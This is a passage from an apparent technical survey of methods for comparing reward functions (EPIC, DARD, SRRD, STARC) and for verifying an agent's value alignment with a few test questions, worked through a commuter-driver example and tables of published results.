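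Wulfe and colleagues replaced the random moves with realistic ones. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) needs a transition model, a program that predicts which states can follow a given state and action. The formula is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × average of R(s′, A, S″) − average of R(s, A, S′) − γ × average of R(S′, A, S″)

Here S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. Shaping still cancels, and the final step is again a Pearson distance. The last average can still include impossible moves, because S″ follows s′ rather than S′, but those moves stay close to where the agent is.

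From home, the driver can go to the junction or the office. From either of those, the next state is the office. The first stretch of highway therefore gets

−3.0 + (−2.4) − (−4.3) − (−1.2) = 0.1

where −4.3 is the average reward for leaving home and −1.2 is the average for the step after that. The city centre gets −0.1, and the other two steps get 0. All the reward now sits on the driver's one real choice, with the familiar gap of 0.2.

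| Altered reward function | Best route | EPIC distance | DARD distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential of 4 at the junction | highway | 0 | 0 |
| +9 for the impossible jump home | highway | 0.45 | 0 |
| Last stretch of highway scored −3.4 | city centre | 0.13 | 1 |

The distance is as high as 1 because this driver has only one decision to make, and it is reversed. In a larger world, one wrong choice would count for less. The zero in the second row holds only while the road map stays the same. If someone built a road from the junction back home, the error of 9 would matter, and EPIC's inclusion of it would be justified.

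### How well DARD predicts

Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in two simulated worlds: Bouncing Balls, where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding moving balls, and a version of Reacher, the robot-arm task from the tests by Tien and colleagues. One test reward, called Feasibility, equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible steps and random noise on impossible ones. They fitted a second reward function to the shaped rewards, learned a third from comparisons of trajectories, and trained policies on all of them. The distances below use steps from an agent acting at random, and higher returns are better.

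| World | Reward function | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Bouncing Balls | Feasibility | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Fitted | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | From comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Reacher | Feasibility | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Reacher | Fitted | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
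| Reacher | From comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC gives large distances to reward functions that work well, and in Reacher it puts the one that fails closer to the true reward than the one that succeeds. To confirm that the shuffled, often impossible steps EPIC uses were the cause, the researchers trained another reward function on steps of that kind. Its EPIC distance was only 0.014 in Bouncing Balls and 0.027 in Reacher.

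DARD ranks the reward functions correctly in both worlds, but no fixed distance marks a reward function as good, and comparing distances across worlds means little. In Reacher, a distance of 0.050 went with full success and 0.064 with a return 60% lower. In Bouncing Balls, a distance of 0.110 went with a better return than the true reward produced.

The results held up when the researchers replaced the exact transition model with one learned by a neural network, except in Reacher with the expert's steps. There, small errors in the predicted states made the reward functions look closer than they were. For example, the distance for the reward learned from comparisons dropped from 0.251 to 0.210.

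DARD did badly in the PointMaze world from the EPIC experiments. On steps from random movement, it measured a fitted reward as 0.195 from the true reward, while EPIC measured 0.015. The agent moves only a tiny distance per step, so all possible steps from one place have almost the same reward. DARD compares each step with its neighbours, which leaves little except the network's noise. When the researchers made each step five times as long, the DARD distance dropped to 0.016. A commuter's reward would probably cause the same trouble if it were calculated for every ten metres of road, but not if it were calculated from junction to junction.

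### When most steps are missing from the data

Both methods need a reward for every step in their formulas. Sometimes the only rewards available are those for a list of recorded steps, and the function can't be queried for the rest. On a grid of 100 cells there are at least 10,000 conceivable steps, but an agent that moves one cell at a time in four directions can take fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) study this problem in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*.

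Missing steps distort EPIC because the usual estimate sums the recorded rewards and divides by the number of steps there should have been. Suppose the driver's impossible moves are absent from the records. This doesn't affect the original reward, which was zero for those moves. In the shaped version, the missing moves included a −4 and a +4 that were needed to cancel the potential, so the EPIC distance between the original and shaped rewards comes out at 0.30 instead of 0.

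Nyanhongo and colleagues measured how missing steps affect canonicalisation in a world with eight states. They gave every step a true reward of 1, added random shaping, and canonicalised the same step 1,000 times. When no steps were missing, the result never varied. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the steps missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) uses a longer formula:

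C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S1) − R(s, A, S2) − γR(S3, A, S4) + γ²R(S1, A, S5) − γR(S2, A, S6) + γR(S3, A, S6) − γ²R(S4, A, S5)]

| Symbol | States it stands for |
|---|---|
| S1 | those that follow s′ |
| S2 | those that follow s, except states that end the episode |
| S3 | all those from which a recorded step starts |
| S4 | those that follow S3 |
| S5 | those that follow S1 |
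| S6 | those that follow S2 |

The terms with s′ and s cancel the potentials of the step's two states, as in EPIC and DARD. The term with S3 and S4 brings in the whole dataset, which DARD's local averages leave out. These three terms leave the average potentials of S1, S2, S3 and S4. Each of the four remaining terms cancels one of these averages, and the new potentials they introduce at S5 and S6 cancel in pairs.

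Most of the formula uses steps that follow the environment's dynamics, so they are likely to be in the data. The last two terms don't, because S6 doesn't follow from S3, nor S5 from S4. Some of their steps will still be in the data, since S2 is part of S3 and S1 is part of S4. If any are missing, the cancellation is only approximate.

A theorem bounds how much shaping each method can leave in the rewards when steps are missing. It assumes that the two reward samples cover the same steps and differ only by shaping, and that hardly any steps that follow the dynamics are missing. If M is the largest potential and Z is the largest true reward, the relative error is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD.

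Most of this apparent threefold advantage over EPIC seems to come from the way the theorem scales the error. The shaping left over in the worst case is at most 2M for each method. Dividing 2M by two, three and six times Z gives the three limits, where two, three and six are the numbers of terms that remain in each formula when the vulnerable ones drop out. A formula with more terms has a higher maximum canonical reward, so the same leftover shaping looks smaller relative to it. The averages in a long formula will rarely all reach their maximum together, so the experiments are better evidence than these limits.

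Nyanhongo and colleagues measured the distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it on a 20 × 20 grid and in a version of Bouncing Balls, using steps sampled from 1 to 2,000 episodes of random behaviour. The two rewards are equivalent, so the correct distance is 0. SRRD approached 0 fastest as the data grew, followed by DARD and then EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the data always covered less than 10% of the conceivable steps, and EPIC did little better than a plain Pearson distance without canonicalisation. But the experiment tests only whether a method recognises equivalent rewards, so a method that always returned 0 would get a perfect score.

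The other experiment also tests whether SRRD can tell different rewards apart. The researchers simulated or collected behaviour from several agents in each of seven settings, including StarCraft II battles, robot tasks and hospital records. They described each agent's behaviour with reward functions, some written by hand or taken from game scores and others inferred with three kinds of inverse reinforcement learning. A program then tried to identify which agent a reward function belonged to by finding the most similar reward functions whose agents were already known. A value learner does something similar when it sorts people into groups.

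SRRD had the highest accuracy in 23 of the 28 combinations of setting and reward type. Averaged over all 28, accuracy was 67.3% for the plain Pearson distance, 69.9% for EPIC, 70.0% for DARD and 73.6% for SRRD. SRRD's lead was sometimes large, as in one test with drones, where it reached 78.3% against 65.1% for DARD. Its advantage was clearest for rewards that didn't come from inverse reinforcement learning. The researchers had added potential shaping to some of these themselves. With inferred rewards its lead was usually smaller, and Nyanhongo and colleagues suggest that these rewards may differ in ways that potential shaping doesn't cover. None of the canonicalisation formulas can remove such differences, even when the differences don't affect behaviour.

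## STARC and what a small distance guarantees

In the driver's example, the EPIC distance was 0.13 for a reward function that sends the driver the wrong way and 0.45 for one whose only mistake is about a jump that no road allows. A reward distance can't serve as a safety check unless we know what a small distance rules out. Skalse and colleagues address this problem in the STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) paper. They define two properties that a reward distance needs, construct a family of distances with both, and prove that EPIC has neither.

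### Soundness and completeness

Let R₁ be the driver's true reward function and R₂ the learned one, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under each. Suppose a program switches from policy π₁ to π₂ because π₂ does at least as well under the learned reward. The worst-case regret is the most true reward that any such switch can lose. Skalse and colleagues measure this loss against the range of the true reward, which is the gap between the average totals of the best and worst policies, because a loss of 0.15 matters far more when the range is 0.2 than when it is 200.

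A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that every switch the learned reward favours satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

A small distance then guarantees that no switch loses much. The distance is complete if there is a constant L above zero such that at least one favoured switch satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

so a large distance means that a large loss is possible.

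Soundness and completeness are each easy to get without the other. A distance of 1 between any two reward functions that rank policies differently is sound, because no loss can exceed the whole range, but it gives a tiny error the same distance as a large one. A distance of 0 between every pair is complete but can't distinguish any reward functions.

So far, regret has meant the loss from following the policy that is best under the learned reward. The new definition covers every switch to a policy that scores higher under the learned reward, including a switch from one mediocre policy to another. This is sensible because training often stops before it reaches the best policy, but it makes the standard much stricter.

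### Canonicalise, normalise, compare

Canonicalisation removes differences that never affect how policies rank. EPIC removes potential shaping. STARC also removes S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action (S′ is the state the action leads to). Two reward functions differ only by S′-redistribution if every action has the same average reward under both. For example, the tunnel rewards of −6.45 (open) and −4.45 (shut) differ from the true −5.3 and −5.6 only in this way if the tunnel is open half the time. An impossible outcome has probability zero, so changing its reward is also S′-redistribution. STARC therefore removes the difference made by the +9 for the impossible jump.

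The paper's most practical way of canonicalising, Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL), uses the value function V of a fixed policy. V(s) is the average total reward an agent following this policy collects from state s onwards.

C(R)(s, a, s′) = average over S′ of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γ × V(S′)]

Here S′ ranges over the states that action a can actually lead to, weighted by their real probabilities. The result is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow the fixed policy than to follow the policy from the start. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s), so the shaping terms cancel, and averaging over S′ removes redistribution. The policy doesn't have to be good and can even act at random, as long as it is the same for both reward functions.

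Normalising divides the canonical reward by its overall size, which removes differences of scale. The last step measures the distance between the two normalised rewards.

Suppose the driver can go through the city centre, take the highway or head for the tunnel, which is open half the time and otherwise forces a detour through the city centre. The fixed policy chooses each option a third of the time. Its average total under the true reward is (−5.6 − 5.4 − 5.45) / 3 = −5.48, and subtracting this from each option's total gives the canonical rewards. The table shows the same calculation for the learner that gave efficiency and sustainability equal weights.

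| | City centre | Highway | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, on average | −5.60 | −5.40 | −5.45 |
| Canonical | −0.12 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Normalised | −0.79 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Equal-weights reward, on average | −3.80 | −3.30 | −3.85 |
| Canonical | −0.15 | 0.35 | −0.20 |
| Normalised | −0.35 | 0.81 | −0.46 |

Dividing each canonical row by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, gives the normalised rows. The length is 0.147 for the true reward and 0.430 for the learned one. The normalised rows differ by 0.44, 0.25 and 0.69, so the straight-line distance between them is 0.86. Halving this distance keeps the scale between 0 and 1 and gives a STARC distance of 0.43.

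The next table compares this with three other rewards. The regret columns show the loss as a share of the range, which is 0.2.

| Learned reward | STARC distance | Worst-case regret | Regret of the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel −6.45 if open, −4.45 if shut | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Weights of 2.2 and 1 instead of 2 and 1 | 0.25 | 45% | 25% |
| Equal weights | 0.43 | 77% | 0% |
| True reward with all signs reversed | 1 | 100% | 100% |

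The distance rises with worst-case regret, as it should, but it doesn't follow the last column. The equal-weights reward leads to the right route, the highway, yet it is further from the truth than the 2.2-to-1 reward, which leads to the tunnel. The worst switch under equal weights is from heading for the tunnel on ten days out of eleven and the highway on the other day to heading for the city centre every day. The two policies tie under equal weights, but the switch lowers the driver's true reward by 0.155 a day. Someone who is sure of finding the best policy and cares about nothing else would rank these two rewards the other way round. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

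*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), which applies STARC to learners with a wrong model of the agent, gives a distance of 0 for rewards that rank policies alike, 1 for opposite rankings, and about 0.5 for unrelated rewards. It adds that almost all pairs of rewards are close to unrelated. With straight-line distances, unrelated rewards are actually 0.71 apart, the same as for EPIC. A learned reward at a straight-line distance of 0.65 from the true reward has therefore captured almost nothing of it.

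### Why the theorems hold

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete, and is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike. The reason is easiest to see geometrically. The driver's policies form a triangle, with "always take the city centre", "always take the highway" and "always head for the tunnel" at the corners and mixtures of them inside. A reward function is an arrow across this triangle, pointing towards higher totals. Shaping and redistribution don't turn the arrow, and scaling only changes its length. If two arrows point in nearly the same direction, any change of policy that raises one reward and lowers the other must be nearly perpendicular to both arrows, so the loss can't be large. As the angle between the arrows widens, larger losses become possible. With more states, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape with many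 sides, but the argument is the same.

This picture also gives a rule for cautious optimisation. The arrow for the 2.2-to-1 reward is 29 degrees from the true one, so any switch within 61 degrees of the learned arrow (90 minus 29) is within 90 degrees of the true arrow and can't reduce true reward. Measured from the learned arrow, switching from the city centre to the tunnel is at 15 degrees and from the city centre to the highway at 45 degrees, and both benefit the driver. Switching from the highway to the tunnel is at 75 degrees, and it lowers the driver's true reward by 0.05. A program given only the learned reward and the fact that its distance from the true reward is at most 0.25 could accept the first two switches and refuse the third.

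The theorems prove that U and L exist, but they don't guarantee tight bounds. In the soundness proof, if normalised rewards differ by at most δ at every step, any policy's total differs by at most δ / (1 − γ), and switching to a policy that the learned reward favours loses at most twice that. With γ = 0.95 this limit is 40δ, before the proof converts the result back into a share of the range. The real loss is usually far smaller. In the driver's tiny world, worst-case regret was between 1 and 1.8 times the distance.

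Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors, because both track the same quantity. Call them A and B. Completeness means that A is at most worst-case regret divided by A's constant L, and soundness means that worst-case regret is at most B times B's constant U. Putting these together gives

A ≤ (U of B / L of A) × B

and the same holds with A and B swapped. In a 2025 summary of the paper, Skalse concludes that nobody can improve on STARC without giving up some of its desirable properties. As mathematics this is right, but a constant factor can hide a lot. Two distances that never differ by more than a factor of 50 could still rank most pairs of learned rewards differently.

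### Opposite rewards with a tiny EPIC distance

EPIC removes shaping but not redistribution, and Skalse and colleagues use this gap to prove that no EPIC-like distance is sound. An EPIC-like distance is one that canonicalises for shaping alone, then normalises and compares. The proof shrinks two opposed reward functions and adds the same large, harmless redistribution to each, until the redistribution makes up nearly all of both.

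In a version of the driver example, reward A gives 1 for taking the highway and 0 for heading for the tunnel. Reward B gives the reverse, so the two rank all policies in opposite order. Suppose both rewards also include the same bonus for finding the tunnel open and an equal penalty for finding it shut. The tunnel is open half the time, so the bonus and penalty cancel on average and no policy's expected reward changes.

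In the table, A is the true reward. The EPIC distances are computed with γ = 0.9, equal weight on all 32 conceivable steps between home and the three ways of arriving, and zero reward for impossible steps. The last column gives the upper limit on regret from Gleave and colleagues' theorem.

| Bonus and penalty | EPIC distance | STARC distance | Actual regret | EPIC's limit on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
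| 0 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 690 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 | 740 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 770 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 1 | 1 | 770 |

A researcher who got a distance of 0.006 would reasonably think the learned reward was excellent, but a program that optimised it would do the worst thing available. DARD and SRRD, which also cancel only shaping, fail in the same way here.

EPIC's regret theorem holds however large the bonus is. It limits the loss to an amount proportional to the EPIC distance multiplied by the typical size of the individual rewards. As the bonus grows, the distance shrinks and the rewards grow, so this limit hardly changes. Soundness instead compares the loss with the range of totals that policies can earn, which is 1 here regardless of the bonus. Skalse and colleagues argue that this is the right comparison, since a loss matters in relation to what the agent could have won or lost. That seems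 right for anyone deciding whether to use a learned reward. Skalse and colleagues also extend EPIC's limit to every favoured switch, so EPIC does provide a guarantee that covers all environments at once, but it isn't very informative.

The unsoundness theorem also holds in deterministic environments, because the large, harmless reward values can be assigned to impossible transitions.

EPIC isn't complete either. Suppose a driver is rewarded only for turning left at one junction, and gets 1 if the turn leads to a clear road and 0.1 if it leads to a jam. A second reward function swaps the two numbers. Under both, a policy's total reward depends only on how often the driver turns left, so the two functions rank policies the same way in every environment, yet the EPIC distance between them is above zero. DARD fails completeness because its formula can include impossible steps. In the paper's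 example, the agent cycles through three states in a fixed order whatever it does. All policies earn the same reward, but two reward functions that differ only on impossible steps have a positive DARD distance.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also prove a regret bound for SRRD, under which regret goes to zero as the distance does, provided two of the groups of states in their formula have the same distribution. The tunnel example is a reason to read this bound with the same care.

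### Tests on random environments

Counterexamples don't show how often a problem occurs, so Skalse and colleagues generated 192 random environments, each with 32 states and four actions. An action typically led to about five possible next states. In each environment they drew 16 pairs of random reward functions, some of them sparse, rescaled or shaped. Two random reward functions are nearly always unrelated, so they moved from the first function in each pair to the second in 16 equal steps and compared the first with the function at each step, which gave 49,152 comparisons.

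For each comparison, they found the best policy under each reward, scored it with the other reward, and averaged the two losses, each as a share of the range of returns. They then checked how well 222 distances correlated with this regret. Each distance combined one of six ways of canonicalising with ways of measuring size and difference. These measures were the sum or maximum of the entries' absolute values, the straight-line length, and versions of these weighted by how likely each step is. In the table, the standard version uses straight-line length throughout, as EPIC and DARD do, and the worst version is the one with the lowest correlation among those that include the normalising step.

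| Canonicalisation | Standard version | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| Smallest reward that differs only by shaping | 0.778 | 0.815 | 0.489 |
| Value function, shaping only | 0.782 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

In the standard version, STARC accounts for about 73% of the variation in regret, a modest improvement over EPIC's 61% or so. STARC's bigger advantage is that it still works with a poor choice of how to measure size or difference. Without normalisation, every distance did badly, with no correlation above 0.333.

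The best result, 0.876, came from a distance that isn't a true STARC distance. It removes only shaping, but it weights steps by their probability, so impossible steps drop out. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this may have much the same effect as removing redistribution. The STARC versions that normalise are all equivalent up to constants in theory, but their results ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, so the constants matter in practice.

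The experiment's design may have made EPIC look better than it is. Moving from one reward to another in equal steps changes every entry by the same fraction, including entries for the roughly 27 next states that an action can't reach. EPIC's distance therefore rises with regret even though most of what it measures is irrelevant. Testing with neural networks, which tend to be unreliable on impossible steps, would probably have widened the gap between EPIC and STARC. The experiment also measured only the regret of the best policies, which is a less demanding test than the worst case in the theorems.

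In continuous worlds, researchers have to estimate the distance from samples. Skalse and colleagues tried this in Reacher, a robot-arm task, using a network that learned the value function of a random policy. On a scale from 0 to 2, they estimated a shaped copy of the true reward at 0.90, a reward with a second, less valuable target at 1.26, a random reward at 1.38, and the reversed true reward at 1.71. The order is right, but the first number should have been 0 and the last should have been 2. They explain the errors by saying that noise in the estimate always adds to the distance, but the estimate for the reversed reward was too low. It seems more likely that noise in the estimates for both rewards makes any two rewards look less related, which pulls every distance towards 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards. Either way, the estimates can rank several learned rewards, but the guarantee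 for a small distance can't be used if the procedure never returns one.

It is less clear whether distance predicts success for rewards that people would actually use. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied four methods that revise a reward function over several rounds, and measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's reference reward. All the methods produced rewards far closer to the reference than chance, but further rounds brought them no closer. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on ten robot manipulation tasks and +0.08 on simulated moving robots, so closeness to the reference did not predict the score overall. On individual tasks the correlation was as strong as 0.4, positive on some and negative on others.

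This isn't direct evidence against STARC, which the study didn't test. The study used steps from a competent policy, the kind of narrow coverage that hid Mirage's false goal. And among rewards that are all fairly close to the reference, the remaining differences in score may depend more on how easy each reward is to train with, which no distance of this kind measures.

### What the guarantee leaves out for human values

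The guarantee covers only one environment, however good the estimate is. The reward with −6.45 and −4.45 for the tunnel is at distance 0 from the true reward when the tunnel is open half the time, but at 0.87 when it is open nine days out of ten. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a serious limitation, because a researcher can recompute the distance with samples from the new environment. Recomputing works for a new road map that somebody can simulate, but less well for a change nobody expected. Gleave and colleagues had such changes in mind when they designed EPIC to be independent of the environment. EPIC's guarantee covers all environments but is weak, and so far no distance offers a strong guarantee for all of them.

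For a real commuter, researchers can only measure the distance between learned models, and models that are close together may share a flaw. But if two models of the same commuter are 0.4 apart, then by the triangle inequality at least one of them is 0.2 or more from the true reward function.

The right distance also depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and Abate point out that a program that only has to imitate someone can do without the person's real motives. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) goes further and makes the measure of error depend on the application. If the learned reward is for planning in a known environment, the loss should reflect how well that planning goes. If the use isn't known yet, the paper uses an ordinary distance between the reward values, which brings back the problem of scale.

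The choice of distance also affects what researchers can prove about a learner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies when a program that predicts an agent's reward, while the agent is still learning, can turn a guarantee for its predictions at every step into one for a single final prediction. For convex distances, the guarantee carries over unchanged. For a distance that depends only on the best response, the guarantee for a deterministic final prediction is weaker by a factor equal to the number of actions.

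When a value system's grounding is known, a simpler guarantee limits regret in terms of the errors in the weights. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) shows that if the absolute errors in a person's weights add up to ε, the regret is at most 2ε. If every score lies between 0 and 1, the wrong weights misjudge any option by at most ε, so a choice between two options can go wrong by at most 2ε.

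For the Shanghai driver who ignores sustainability, the errors add up to 0.446, so the limit on regret is 0.89 out of a possible 1. That driver's actual regret on the road network was zero, apart from ties. The guarantee is correct but almost uninformative, as worst-case results often are. The paper reports average regret over 300 sampled situations alongside the worst case, and it would be useful for anyone publishing a STARC distance to do the same.

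All these measures look at one total per option, and a value system has several scores behind each total. Suppose the learned grounding is wrong in a way that happens to cancel for one driver:

| | City centre | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| True efficiency and sustainability | −1.8 and −2.0 | −2.1 and −1.2 |
| Learned efficiency and sustainability | −2.0 and −1.6 | −1.9 and −1.6 |
| Total with weights of 2 and 1, true and learned | −5.6 and −5.6 | −5.4 and −5.4 |
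| Total with weights of 4 and 1, true and learned | −9.2 and −9.6 | −9.6 and −9.2 |

For the driver with weights of 2 and 1, the true and learned totals are identical, so any sensible distance between them is zero. But the learned grounding wrongly ranks the highway as the more efficient route, and it gives the wrong route for a driver with weights of 4 and 1. A researcher who compares people by their weights, or reuses the grounding for someone new, would inherit this mistake, and the zero distance would not reveal it.

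Measuring a separate distance for each value would catch this error, because the two groundings rank the routes in opposite order on efficiency. But it would miss an error in the relative scale of the values. Normalisation removes the scale of each value separately, so a learner that doubled every sustainability score would be at distance zero on both values. Yet a driver with weights of 3 and 1, who prefers the city centre under the true scores (−7.4 against −7.5), would be sent to the highway under the doubled ones (−8.7 against −9.4). To catch both errors, a researcher with access to the true grounding would have to compute the distance for each value alone and for several mixtures, including some with weights that nobody in the data has.

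## Tests designed to tell rival value systems apart

The driver who turned down the city centre, the ring road and the valley road has an efficiency weight between 0.625 and 0.692, and only new options can narrow that range. A useful test offers a choice that drivers at the two ends of the range would make differently.

Suppose a driver can give up x units of efficiency to gain y units of sustainability. With a weight of w on efficiency, the trade costs w × x and brings in (1 − w) × y. The two are equal when

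w = y / (x + y)

Drivers whose weight is below this break-even accept the trade, and drivers whose weight is above it refuse. The break-even for giving up 0.35 to gain 0.65 is 0.65, so the answer shows whether the driver's weight is above or below 0.65. The choice between the tunnel and the highway is the same trade at twice the size (0.7 against 1.3), which is why drivers switched to the tunnel at 0.65.

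If x and y add up to 1, the break-even is simply y, so an experimenter can aim a question anywhere in the range. Here are three questions for the driver whose true weight is two thirds:

| Efficiency given up | Sustainability gained | Break-even | Answer | Range afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 | no | 0.65 to 0.692 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | yes | 0.65 to 0.67 |
| 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.66 | no | 0.66 to 0.67 |

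The range started 0.067 wide and is now 0.01 wide. Each well-placed question roughly halves it.

### One wrong answer

Now suppose the driver mistakenly says yes to the first question. The range becomes 0.625 to 0.65. The experimenter asks about break-evens of 0.64 and 0.645, the driver correctly says no both times, and the search ends with a range of 0.645 to 0.65. That range is narrower than the one from the error-free search, but it excludes the true weight. No later answer can correct the error, because every later question falls inside the wrong range.

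A slip does leave a warning sign, though: the answers after it all push towards the same edge. The experimenter can then ask about a trade beyond that edge, such as 0.34 for 0.66. A driver who was really below 0.65 would accept it, but this driver refuses.

Mistakes are common near the break-even. If the driver chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with weights of 2 and 1, refusing the first trade is better than accepting it by only 0.05, so the driver gets it wrong 49% of the time. An experimenter who repeated the question and went with the majority would need about 4,300 answers to be right 95% of the time. Offering 3.5 units for 6.5 keeps the break-even at 0.65 but widens the gap to 0.5, so about 40 answers are enough. Scaling up the trade like this works only if people's errors depend on the gap alone, and someone comparing two very long trips may make bigger mistakes.

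### Certifying an agent with a few questions

A tester who already knows the right answers can use fewer questions. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares this kind of testing to a driving test. A human wants to know whether a robot that has already learned a reward function behaves well enough by the human's own reward function. The robot passes at tolerance ε if, from every starting situation, its policy earns at most ε less of the human's reward than the best policy would. The aim is to find the shortest test that keeps the rates of wrong passes and wrong failures below chosen limits.

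The test for the driver's roads is easy to build. While the tunnel is shut, the driver, whose weight is two thirds, prefers the highway. A robot will choose it too if its weight is between 0.625 and 0.692, the limits set by the valley road and the ring road. The city centre sets no tighter limit, so two questions are enough: highway or valley road, and highway or ring road. Once the tunnel opens, the driver prefers it. A robot will choose the tunnel over the highway if its weight is above 0.65. The other roads have lower thresholds, so one question is enough: tunnel or highway.

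Brown and colleagues do the same for whole environments. Take any situation, an action a that is best for the human and an action b that isn't. Let Φ(a) be the expected feature totals, such as time and fuel, from taking a and behaving well afterwards. The robot's weights w′ must satisfy

w′ · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0

for every such pair. A standard optimisation method, linear programming, then removes the inequalities that follow from the others. They prove that if a robot meets the rest, every policy that is best for the robot is also best for the human. The inequality has to be strict, because otherwise a robot with weights of zero would pass while being free to do anything at all.

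If the robot can report its weights, the tester needs one query. If it can report only the reward in single situations, the tester can solve for the weights with at most as many queries as there are features. Comparisons between trips also work.

The proof assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it always does what is best under some weighted sum, and that both sides use the same features. Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption. The certificate also covers only the environment it was built for. For example, robots with weights of 0.63 and 0.69 both pass the two-question test but choose differently once the tunnel opens.

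### When the tester can only watch

Without the rationality assumption, a tester who can only observe actions can never be certain that a robot's values are correct. Brown and colleagues prove this with a robot that acts at random. If it tosses a coin to choose between two routes, it takes the right one ten times in a row about once in a thousand tries. The chance keeps shrinking with more observations but never reaches zero. A robot that goes wrong 1% of the time is more worrying, since it has a 37% chance of making no mistakes in 100 observations. And if a robot's behaviour doesn't come from a reward function, good behaviour at one junction is no evidence of how it will behave at the next.

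Brown and colleagues therefore tried three shortcuts for choosing where to check the robot's action. The first checks critical states, where the best action is much better than the average one. The second uses a method for teaching a reward function with as few demonstrations as possible, and checks the robot at every step of those demonstrations. The third checks only the situations behind the inequalities that remained after linear programming.

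In randomly generated grid worlds, tests based on the robot's weights or its preferences between trajectories made no mistakes. The teaching shortcut was nearly perfect, while the third shortcut needed fewer questions but passed more bad robots. The number of critical states grew with the size of the grid even when the reward function was no more complex, so most of the critical-state test's questions were redundant. In one grid, the rewards were 50 for reaching the goal, −50 for touching water and −1 for each ordinary cell. Two preference questions were enough to certify any rational robot there. One checked that it would rather reach the goal than wander, and the other that it would rather wander than touch water.

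People usually can't write down their own reward function, so Brown and colleagues had a program ask a simulated person to compare trajectories in a driving simulator, then turned the answers into a test for candidate reward functions. They dropped redundant questions and those on which the person's estimated preference was too weak. The best tests classified every candidate correctly, and one of them used only six of the 100 original questions. Accuracy hardly improved beyond 50 answers.

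This result uses a narrow standard, under which a candidate counted as aligned if it agreed with the true reward on the questions the program had generated, more than 1,000 of them before filtering. The short test therefore predicted success on a long test of the same kind, but nobody checked how the candidates would drive.

A pilot study using the researchers' own preferences reached at most 72% accuracy on a set of candidates chosen to be roughly balanced between good and bad. The researchers judged a candidate good if its best trajectory looked reasonable, a procedure they call unjustified. I would read the pilot as a sign that the method runs on human answers, but not as a measure of how well it works on them.

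### Changing the roads instead of the question

An experimenter can also learn more by changing the agent's environment and watching what it does. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two reasons why behaviour fails to determine a reward function. Some reward functions differ only in notation, such as the scale of the rewards or a constant added to all of them. Others differ in substance, but the experiment was too limited to reveal the difference.

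One example is an agent that always heads for place x in a maze. Place y may be worthless, or it may have a smaller reward that the agent collects whenever y is on its way. To find out, the experimenter can rebuild the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y is 4. If the agent then goes to y, y has value. With a discount factor of 0.8 per step, y must be worth at least about 21% as much as x.

With complete control over where actions lead, Amin and Singh can recover the whole reward function, apart from its scale and a constant. The procedure assumes that rewards depend only on the place and that the agent behaves optimally:

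1. Pair up the places and let the agent choose between the two in each pair. The winners go through to the next round, which finds the best place. The same contest in reverse finds the worst.
2. In every other place, offer a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to the best place with some probability and to the worst place otherwise.
3. Raise the probability where the agent stayed, lower it where the agent gambled, and repeat.

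Suppose an agent values a place at 0.4, on a scale from 0 for the worst place to 1 for the best. Offered a gamble between the best and worst places instead, it accepts a 50% chance of the best but refuses a 25% chance, so the value must lie between 0.25 and 0.5. One environment can test all places at once. With 100 places, it takes seven environments to find the best place, seven to find the worst, and seven more to narrow every value to within 0.01.

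Verification takes even less testing. Brown and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to check a rational robot against a known reward function, however many places there are, and that the result of the check holds for every environment with the same places and rewards. For a place worth 0.4 and a tolerance of 0.05, the robot must refuse a 35% gamble in one environment and accept a 45% gamble in the other. With a discount factor of 0.9, that tolerance limits the robot's loss to 1 out of a possible 10. The tester must see the robot's entire policy in both environments.

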